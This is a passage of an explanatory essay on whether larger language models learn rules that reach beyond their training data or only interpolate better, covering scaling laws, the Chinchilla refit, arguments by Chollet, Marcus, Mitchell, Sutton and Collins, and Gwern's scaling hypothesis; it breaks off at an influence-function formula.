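# Does Making Language Models Larger Help Them Handle New Structure, or Only Cases Close to Their Training Data?

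## Model size, training data and scaling laws

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Larger models predict text more accurately than smaller ones, and the improvement follows curves, called scaling laws, that are regular enough for developers to use in planning training runs. But a scaling law describes average performance on text similar to the training data. It doesn't show how much size helps with facts that the training data rarely mentions, or with problems that recombine parts of that data or lie outside it altogether. Some researchers think larger models only get better at filling the gaps between familiar examples. Others think they learn rules that apply beyond those examples, and a third group doubts that the distinction makes sense for this kind of data.

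### What a language model learns to do

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model calculates these probabilities using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Model size, written N, is the number of parameters. The parameters start with random values. The training software feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over a very large body of text, whose length in tokens is written D.

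The loss measures a model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. These losses are in nats, and dividing by 0.69 converts them to bits. The Interconnects newsletter essay *How scaling changes model behavior* explains bits as the number of yes-no questions needed to settle on the next word. A loss of 1.94 nats is about 2.8 such questions per token.

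Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each training token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text.

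Model size is harder to define than it used to be. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral previewed in October 2026, has one trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are "active", meaning that they are used to process any one token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The classic scaling laws come from dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

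### The formula and its history

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss falls as a power of model size when data are plentiful, and as a power of data when the model is large enough. For size, their fit was L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 at any starting size. They also tested the models out of distribution, on text from sources other than the training web pages. Loss on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl fell in parallel with loss on the training source, and stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. But all of these collections are full of ordinary prose, so this result is weak evidence about material that the training pages do not cover.

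Kaplan and colleagues advised spending new compute mainly on model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice the data. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods was to fit a single formula to all the final losses:

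L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. For example, many words could reasonably follow "She opened the", and the preceding text doesn't determine which one the writer chose. The second, the size term, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with unlimited training. The third, the data term, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, usually in a single pass through the text. The Greek exponents set how fast the size and data terms shrink as N and D grow.

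The published constants need correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original figures and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α (size) | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
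| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β (data) | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

Two mistakes account for the gap. The original fitting software averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at typical data sizes. The size exponent, which matters most for a question about model size, barely changed, and the difference between 0.34 and 0.35 is within statistical error.

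Exponents from different papers are not always comparable. Kaplan's 0.076 looks small next to Hoffmann's 0.34 because it applies to the whole loss, with no separate E, whereas Hoffmann's applies only to the part of the loss that more parameters can remove. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives α ≈ 0.46 and β ≈ 0.51 for Hoffmann's law. Those values are closer to Hoffmann's exponents for dividing a compute budget between size and data (0.46 and 0.54 by the curve-fitting method) than to Hoffmann's α and β.

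### What ten times the parameters buys

With α = 0.34, increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the size term by 10^−0.34, or about 0.46. Increasing them a hundredfold multiplies it by about 0.21. The table applies the published constants to three models, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Size term | Share of the first row | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 100% | 2.207 |
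| 10 billion | 0.162 | 46% | 2.015 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 21% | 1.927 |

The first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.192. The second lowers it by 0.088 and takes ten times as much compute. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only another 0.074, because E and the data term do not depend on size. With the re-fitted exponent, the size term falls to 45% and then 20% of its starting value, instead of 46% and 21%. The debate starts from these diminishing returns, and nobody in it disputes the arithmetic.

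Small reductions in loss can still matter a lot in practice. The Interconnects essay illustrates this with an example from chip manufacturing, where a process of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable and 90% of the time if each step is 99.99% reliable. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for a model that lacks a particular piece of knowledge and so makes the same error every time that knowledge is needed.

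The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so at the best division the size term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. With the published constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a worse size term than Gopher (0.083 against 0.052) but a much better data term (0.163 against 0.251), and a lower total loss (1.94 against 1.99). Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters. Comparing two models by size alone can therefore be very misleading when their training data differ.

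Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The re-fitted constants support it, but the published ones imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because α and β are nearly equal. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards.

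Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the large difference between their advice and that of Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offers a simpler explanation based on how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a very small model. The paper's simulation applied Hoffmann's formula to models of Kaplan's sizes, counted parameters in Kaplan's way, and produced an exponent for optimal size close to Kaplan's 0.73. On this account, the two sets of measurements largely agree, but Kaplan's team extrapolated too far from a slope that held only near the model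 sizes they had measured.

Hoffmann's formula is an approximation because it treats the effects of size and data as separate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the two interact, so raising both together lowers the loss more than the formula predicts. Their version raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power k, and is the same as Hoffmann's when k = 1. On one large set of training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the loss of larger models from 1.48% to 0.47%. Hoffmann's formula is least accurate, with errors of several percent, when a model is very large or very small for the amount of training data. Errors of that size matter when planning an expensive run, but they do not change the finding that gains are smooth and diminishing.

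### Why an average can improve while rare cases do not

Suppose 99 in every 100 test cases are of a common kind and one is of a rare kind, and each case has four possible continuations. A model that knows nothing about the rare kind can do no better than chance on those cases, giving each continuation a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.39.

| | Loss on common cases | Loss on rare cases | Average loss |
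|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.509 |
| Larger model | 0.30 | 1.39 | 0.311 |
| Larger model that has also mastered the rare cases | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.297 |

The average loss drops by 39% from the first row to the second, though the larger model has learned nothing about the rare cases. In the third row, the model has mastered them completely, which lowers the average by a further 0.014. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly whether a model makes no progress on rare cases or masters them completely.

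Real training runs are uneven in the same way. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens of a fixed test text across more than 110 runs. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token typically stayed high, dropped within a short interval and then levelled off. For some tokens it never dropped. The same pattern appeared when the team varied only model size, training 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to every token's loss, which biases the results somewhat towards this pattern. However, the fitted curves add up to very nearly the measured average, which they would not do if the fitting had created the steps.

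### Four kinds of test case

Researchers have to sort test cases by their distance from the training data to learn how model size affects more than average performance. For example, a training set of simple letter codes might contain many thousands of examples that shift every letter 13 places along the alphabet, a handful that shift every letter 8 places, and many that move the first letter of a word to the end.

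| Kind of case | Relation to the training data | Example, applied to APPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Many examples of the same rule | Move each letter 13 places: NCCYR |
| Rare | A few examples of the same rule | Move each letter 8 places: IXXTM |
| New combination | Each part familiar, the pairing absent | Move each letter 13 places, then put the first letter last: CCYRN |
| Outside coverage | The rule itself absent | Move each letter by the alphabet position of the letter before it: AQFBQ |

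In the debate over larger models, interpolation generally means success on cases that lie among well-covered training examples, as in the first row, while extrapolation means success on cases that the training data do not cover, as in the last row. The second row is in what could be called a sparse region of the training distribution, which is inside the range of the data but has few examples to learn from.

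The letter puzzles adapt those in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which graded its tests in a similar way. Its four grades were, in order: operations seen in training, new pairings of seen operations, pairings with one unseen operation, and wholly unseen ones. The team trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models reproduced the full worked answer in 100% of cases at the first grade, 0.01% at the second and none at the other two. These models were trained on only two basic operations, and a model trained on much of the web may have far more to build on. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy can drop sharply between familiar cases and new combinations.

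The border between the last two rows of the table is debatable. Moving each letter by the position of its predecessor is a new rule, but one could also call it a new pairing of two old skills, shifting letters and looking up their positions. Researchers draw the line in different places, which explains some of their disagreement about larger models. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of work on how people and machines combine known parts, counts new combinations as outside the training domain and as requiring extrapolation. Its example is a test of simple movement commands whose training set omits compound instructions containing the word "jump". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of such tests, treats compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of known parts, as a separate type, but acknowledges that it is hard to pin down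 in experiments.

### Two other uses of the same words

Statisticians use "interpolation" in a different sense, to mean that a model fits every training example exactly. In classical theory, a perfect fit is a warning sign, because a flexible enough model can memorize its examples, errors included, and then fail on new ones. Yet modern neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this benign interpolation and argue that the usual explanation, a built-in preference for simple solutions, lacks a theorem to support it. That discussion is about new data from the same distribution as the training data, not about unfamiliar rules. Large language models also don't normally interpolate in this sense, since they are trained on most of their text about once and their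 loss on it stays well above zero.

"Extrapolation" often means projecting a scaling curve. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, use the word for predicting the loss of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that took 300 times less compute. The researchers are extrapolating here, while the model is still tested on familiar kinds of text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also applies "out-of-distribution" to such forecasts. It finds that forecasts made with Hoffmann's formula become less accurate as the gap in compute widens. A model can fail every case in the last row of the letter table even when the forecast of its average loss is exactly right.

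## The view that larger models only interpolate better

Several researchers expect larger models to keep improving on familiar kinds of text without learning to handle structure missing from their training data. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, have argued this for years. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, holds a more cautious version of this view. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example), and Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, mainly ask whether such models can make discoveries.

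### Chollet: skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

A developer can raise a system's score on a fixed task by supplying more data or more built-in knowledge. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls this "buying" skill and argues that it hides how well the system generalizes. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game using general abilities, so the skill is evidence of those abilities, but a chess program may play well without having any. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks.

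Chollet applies this view to language models in *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained model as a curve fitted to a large dataset, which works like a database of small text-processing programs. A prompt retrieves one program, or a blend of neighbouring ones, and the model applies it. In his account, this allows only "local generalization", which requires many examples close to each new case. A network learning to land on the moon from examples would need thousands or millions of launches, whereas engineers with a theory of physics need one or a few.

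Addition shows why density matters. The sum 1998 + 1 is 1999, but 1999 + 1 is 2000, so changing one digit of the question changes every digit of the answer. A smooth curve handles such jumps badly, however many known sums it passes through.

Chollet notes that these weaknesses have persisted since 2017, even in models 10,000 to 100,000 times larger. He also notes that scaling up models without test-time computation 50,000-fold raised their scores on the first ARC-AGI test only from 0% to about 10%. Model size and training data both increased in these comparisons, so they show that increasing the two together helped little, but they are weak evidence about the effect of either alone.

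Chollet's "kaleidoscope hypothesis" is that a fairly small number of basic ideas recur everywhere in new arrangements. On this view, the models cannot recombine what they know while working on a problem. One of the chapter's own examples fits this claim awkwardly. A model asked to explain how to sort a Python list in the voice of a pirate retrieves one program for the sorting and another for the style, and applies both. The training text may contain no such explanation, so this looks like a new combination of familiar parts. Chollet treats it as movement between nearby points on the fitted curve, so the dispute is partly about how far apart the parts must be before combining them counts as more than interpolation.

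Summaries of the claim tend to omit that Chollet's pessimism is about making models larger while they still answer from a fixed store of what they learned in training. Chollet dates a major change to 2024, when systems began to search for solutions, or adjust their own parameters, during the test. Chollet accepts that OpenAI's o3, which used a great deal of test-time computation, showed signs of real fluid intelligence.

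### Marcus: failures outside the training space

Marcus made an older and more exact argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He trained small neural networks to copy ten-digit binary strings. Networks trained on all 1,024 strings learned the task, but those trained only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, failed on odd ones. Given ten 1s, for example, a network returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference.

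This happens because the training rule changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. Connections from an input that is always 0 therefore keep their random starting values. Each output unit also learns separately, so what nine units learn about copying does not pass to the tenth. Adding units or training on more even numbers does not fix this. Marcus concluded that such networks lack variables, which are placeholders that let one rule ("output whatever came in") apply to any content.

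Marcus's 1998 argument bears directly on model size, but it covers fewer cases than people often assume. Marcus counted an input as inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared in training, even if they never appeared together. By that definition, new combinations of familiar parts count as interpolation, and Marcus left open how well networks handle them. Current language models build almost any word or number out of tokens that occur in their training text, so few inputs fall outside the training space as Marcus defined it. These models also use the transformer design, which runs every token through the same weights, so what they learn about copying one token can carry over to others.

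Marcus later made a broader and looser claim in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. He argues that generative AI fails on anything far enough from its training examples because it works by similarity, whereas people use rules. For example, English speakers can form "outgorbacheved" from a verb they have never heard, because adding -ed does not depend on what the verb resembles.

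Distance from the training data is hard to judge. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus discussed an Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Anthropic's Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never. The shortest solutions take 127 and 255 moves. Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, and readers replied that other chatbots had solved the eight-disc and nine-disc versions for them. Marcus also points out that programs that solve the puzzle are widely available online, so the rule was not new. The test is therefore better evidence that models are unreliable over long procedures than that they fail on new structure.

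### Mitchell: good scores that prove too little

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell credits AI with real achievements, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but reports that models still struggle on tasks that differ enough from their training data. One example is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Apple researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

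A model may score well on a benchmark because the test questions were in its training data. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A model may also score well by using what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes this as interpolating an answer from similar questions without having the general ability that the test is meant to measure.

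More recent models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Models trained to reason at length clearly outperformed earlier ones, but their scores still fluctuated strongly from one version of a problem to the next. A system that had learned the general rule should do equally well whichever numbers appear in the problem. However, both this result and the kiwi problem concern familiar kinds of question. They show that a model can be inconsistent in handling a structure it has already learned, which is different from being unable to learn a new one.

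Mitchell suspects a deeper cause than test design, which is that people learn by intervening in the world, with bodies and purposes of their own, while a language model learns by passively predicting text. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever has also argued that predicting text well requires understanding the world, so one can hold both views.

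### Sutton and Collins: what discovery requires

Sutton objects to the feedback that models learn from. Supervised learning, which includes predicting the next token of existing text, trains a model to reproduce answers that people supply. This feedback rewards matching the human answer and gives no credit for a better one. In *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, The Decoder reported on a June 2026 talk in which Sutton argued that generating ideas becomes discovery only when something evaluates them. That evaluation can come from a checkmate, a formally valid proof, a program that runs, or a reward in a simulated environment.

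Sutton said that some existing systems with such a loop are capable of true discovery, and named the Go program AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code runs on a large language model, so Sutton's argument allows that the same model could be very successful once a checker is attached, though it gives no reason to expect discovery from size alone. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel drew a separate objection from an interview with Sutton, which is that language models cannot keep learning on the job and no amount of scaling will change that without a new architecture.

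In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins (2026) accepts that computers can discover things, even things beyond human powers, in a closed space, meaning a domain whose objects and rules scientists no longer dispute, such as chess, protein folding or solving mathematical problems. In other science, researchers have to decide what counts as data. In the 1980s a program called BACON "rediscovered" Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but its users had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from the noise. According to Collins, scientists settle such questions as a community, in a language that they develop together and learn by immersion. A language model imitates the language of these communities without belonging to them, and adding parameters or text would not make it a member.

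These positions lead to different remedies. Chollet wants systems that recombine ideas during a test, Marcus wants neural networks joined to symbolic rules, and Sutton wants systems that learn from consequences. Mitchell first wants better experiments, modelled on those used to study babies and animals. They would also interpret the same success differently. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Riemann hypothesis in code that a computer can check, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. This is no surprise for Collins, who sees mathematics as a closed space, and Sutton's argument allows for it because a computer can check a proof. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus wrote that the system behind an earlier batch of OpenAI results might be a real step towards general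 intelligence, or might exploit automatic proof-checking and synthetic data in a way that would not work outside mathematics. OpenAI had published too little about its method to tell.

### The combinatorial argument

Chollet and Marcus, and to some extent Mitchell, rely on a line of reasoning that one can set out in steps:

1. Training lowers average loss, which depends mostly on the regions where examples are dense.
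2. A network fits those regions by similarity to the examples, without finding the rule that produced them.
3. The number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of parts.
4. Training data grow far more slowly.
5. Most structures therefore stay far from any example, and extra parameters only make the fit finer where examples already exist.

The third and fourth steps of the argument are easy to check with numbers. Suppose there are 100 basic operations and each problem is a sequence of them. There are 10,000 two-step problems, a trillion six-step problems and 10^20 ten-step problems. Chinchilla's training text had 1.4 trillion tokens. Even if one token could hold a whole example, that text would cover every six-step problem but only about one ten-step problem in 70 million. Ten times as much text would extend full coverage by half a step, while adding parameters would not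 extend it.

Marcus's *Breaking news* cites a study that measured a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text. These models needed exponentially more data to make steady gains on concepts they had supposedly not been trained for.

The argument depends on the second step. A model that had learned the 100 operations, and how to apply one after another, could solve all 10^20 problems after seeing only a tiny fraction of them. The arithmetic shows that memorizing cases and filling the gaps between them cannot be enough, but not whether a model will learn the rule in training. Marcus quotes the computer scientist David Touretzky on when this is least likely: if similar inputs do not lead to similar outputs, as with carrying in addition, a network that works by similarity must see almost every possible case.

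### A theorem about straight lines

The best formal support for the second step comes from a simpler kind of network. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. With one input x, a two-layer ReLU network computes a sum of terms like a·max(0, wx + b). Each term is flat on one side of a point and slopes in a straight line on the other, so the sum is made of straight pieces joined at bends, and past the last bend it is a single straight line.

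Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the predictions of ReLU networks become nearly linear soon after the data end. Their theorem covers an idealized case, an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error in infinitely small steps. Along any direction away from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the deviation from that constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the data. The networks failed to extend quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

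As a simplified example, suppose a network learns y = x² from examples between −2 and 2 and fits them perfectly. At x = 2 the curve has height 4 and slope 4. If the network continues in a straight line from there, it predicts 4x − 4, and its error is (x − 2)².

| x | True value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (inside the data) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |

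More examples between −2 and 2 would not change these errors. Nor would more units, because the theorem already assumes infinitely many. Examples out to 4 would help, since the line would then start at height 16 with slope 8 and reach 64 at x = 10, for an error of 36. A real network's slope would differ somewhat from the one assumed here, but any straight line eventually moves away from a parabola.

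The same paper reports cases in which networks do generalize beyond their training data. ReLU networks extend a linear rule correctly if the training data cover every direction. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extended a quadratic correctly, but four-layer ones did not. Xu and colleagues also studied networks that operate on graphs, with tasks such as finding the shortest route between two points. If the network's design already includes taking a minimum, the network only has to learn a linear function, and it can handle larger graphs than it trained on. Whether a network generalizes beyond its training data thus depends on how well its built-in operations match the task.

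Not much of the theorem carries over to transformers. A transformer multiplies quantities computed from different parts of its input, so its output is not made of straight pieces. Text also has no obvious equivalent of moving further and further in one direction, because a larger number is a longer string of the same ten digits. The theorem assumes an idealized setting in which training hardly changes the network's internal features, whereas language models learn theirs. A language model can also write out intermediate steps and so turn one unfamiliar calculation into several familiar ones. The theorem does show that an arbitrarily large network can fit its training data perfectly and still be badly wrong outside them, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens with language models.

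### Does minimizing loss rule out new ideas?

Training a model to predict what people have already written does not mean that the best possible model would only repeat them, although this is a popular argument for the view. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of what writers do next, and writers sometimes say something new. A model can therefore learn the distribution of what people with new ideas wrote, including how they departed from what came before.

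For instance, suppose that at some point in a certain kind of paper, 999 authors in 1,000 continue in a standard way and one has a new idea. A model that gives the new idea a probability of one in 1,000 has an average loss of 0.0079 at that point. A model that gives it one in a million has a loss of 0.0138. Training therefore favours the first model, which would produce the idea at least once in 1,000 independent attempts about 63% of the time.

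The reply shows that the training objective permits novelty, but not that a real model achieves it. The improvement in loss is tiny, and a finite body of text does not determine which probabilities a model gives to ideas nobody has written down. Most new ideas are also wrong, so a model that matched human authors perfectly would produce far more failures than discoveries. Something would still have to pick out the good ideas, which is Sutton's point about evaluation.

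### What the view predicts

The view is almost impossible to test when it is stated as a slogan. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint most sharply. If "inside the training distribution" includes anything that could be made by recombining existing texts, nothing is obviously outside it. And if people call a task "outside" only after a model has failed at it, the label doesn't explain the failure.

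A fair test would therefore fix the contents of the training data and classify the test cases before anyone sees a result, as Zhao and colleagues did with their letter puzzles. It would then vary the number of parameters while holding the data, the training method and test-time computation constant. Better performance on rare examples of a known rule would not count against the view, since a finer fit could produce it, but the following results would.

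| Test case | Expected if size only improves interpolation | Result that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Known problem with new names or numbers | Scores fluctuate about as much at every size | Fluctuations shrink towards zero as models grow |
| New combination of familiar parts | The gap between seen and unseen combinations stays wide | Larger models close the gap without seeing more combinations |
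| Rule absent from the training data | Accuracy stays near chance at every size | Accuracy rises steadily with size |

The middle row matters most for Chollet and for Marcus's later work. Marcus's 1998 proof does not cover that row, and Chollet holds that almost everything new in the world is a recombination of familiar parts.

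## The view that larger models learn rules that reach beyond their data

The combinatorial argument fails if a model learns the rules behind its examples, because it then doesn't need an example close to every case. Believers in the scaling hypothesis expect models to learn such rules, and larger models to learn more of them. The independent writer Gwern Branwen set out the case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. In the strong version, researchers need only find an architecture that keeps working at larger sizes. They can then train ever bigger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, large networks are necessary but researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence.

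Gwern named Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI at the time, as believers. Sutskever later argued to the podcaster Patel that predicting the next token well requires a model to capture whatever produced the text, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. He added that a good enough model, using only data from ordinary people, could work out what someone far more capable than any real person would do. That would be extrapolation in the full sense, but no such person wrote any of the training text, so nothing in next-token training corrects a model that guesses wrongly about what they would do.

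*AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes Amodei, who judged by eye how fast capabilities were increasing and thought that AI would "get there by 2026 or 2027". This projection from the trend doesn't explain why larger models would learn rules. All of these arguments also concern scaling in general, so they don't show what adding parameters would do if the data stayed the same.

### From falling loss to abstract patterns

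Gwern illustrates the argument with an imagined training run, measuring loss in bits per character.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
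| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader |

Models generally learn common patterns before rarer ones. Once a model has learned the common ones, it can lower its loss further only by learning subtler ones, each of which improves the average very little. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random needs one more bit at that word than a model that understands names and pronouns. Spread over the 73 characters of the sentence, that is 0.014 bits per character. By Gwern's estimate, losing track of whether a character is alive raises the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The last small reductions in loss would therefore require the most intelligence, because the model has already learned the easier patterns.

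Language models have since come close to the human figure without matching people at everything. At roughly four characters per token, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 2.8 bits per token is 0.7 bits per character. The comparison is rough, because the human estimates come from people guessing the next character of other texts. It still reveals a gap in the argument, since a model can equal people on average by being much better at names, dates and stock phrases while remaining worse at reasoning. Gwern's claim was about a model that predicts every string as well as a person would, which matching the human average does not establish.

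### Why a rule can be cheaper than its instances

Even if lower loss requires better answers, a model might get them by storing more cases. The argument from simplicity is that storing cases eventually takes too much capacity. For example, there are 900 three-digit numbers, which make 810,000 ordered pairs to add. Each sum lies between 200 and 1,998 and takes 11 bits, so a complete table of answers needs about 8.9 million bits.

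The school procedure needs far fewer bits than the table. It adds one column at a time, using the two digits and any carry from the column before. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and each result takes 5 bits (4 for the digit and 1 for the new carry), which makes 1,000 bits. If the instructions take another 1,000 bits, the total is 2,000, less than 1/4,000 of the table's size.

| | Table of answers | Column procedure |
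|---|---|---|
| All sums of two three-digit numbers | 8.9 million bits | About 2,000 bits |
| All sums of two four-digit numbers | 1.2 billion bits | The same 2,000 bits |
| A sum missing from the training data | No answer | Correct answer |

The procedure also handles carrying, as in 1999 + 1, where a smooth curve fails. Theorists have proved that small networks can express rules built from parts in this way, so the dispute is about whether networks learn them during training.

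For a few examples, the table takes less space than the procedure. An incomplete table has to record the two numbers as well as their sum, which takes about 31 bits per entry, so 65 stored sums take up as much space as the procedure. In a real network the number is probably much higher. Gwern guesses that a network could memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space an addition algorithm would take, and he calls networks "lazy" because they learn shortcuts and memorized fragments first. He reports a similar pattern in video-game tests, where programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

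The argument therefore gives reason to expect that models will learn rules where training examples are plentiful and varied, but much less reason to expect this where examples are scarce. Gwern accepts that models may see too few examples of rare problems to do better than memorize the answers.

Language models train on more text than they could memorize. Hoffmann's published constants imply that even an ideal predictor would need about 2.4 bits per token to reproduce Chinchilla's training text, or 3.4 trillion bits. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, at a typical 16 bits each, hold only 1.1 trillion bits.

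But if the data is held fixed, a larger model has more room to memorize, so it should be under less pressure to find rules. Gwern's answer is that a big network contains a vast number of small sub-models. Those that fit chance patterns in the data make conflicting predictions that average out, which leaves a preference for simple solutions. This is a conjecture, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out in their work on benign interpolation that no theorem yet supports the usual appeal to simplicity.

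A network may also learn a narrower rule than a person would infer. For example, it could learn three separate column-adders, one for each position. Their tables would take about 3,000 bits, and they would get every three-digit sum right but fail on four digits. Simplicity favours a single reusable adder, but by a small margin compared with the millions of bits that either design saves over a table of every three-digit sum.

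### Tracing answers back to training documents

Some researchers have looked for evidence that models learn rules by studying which training documents affect a model's answers. The important documents should resemble the question on the surface if the model works by similarity, but share an idea or a method with the question if the model has learned something more general.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how an answer would change if one passage counted for slightly more in training, without training the model again:

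influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

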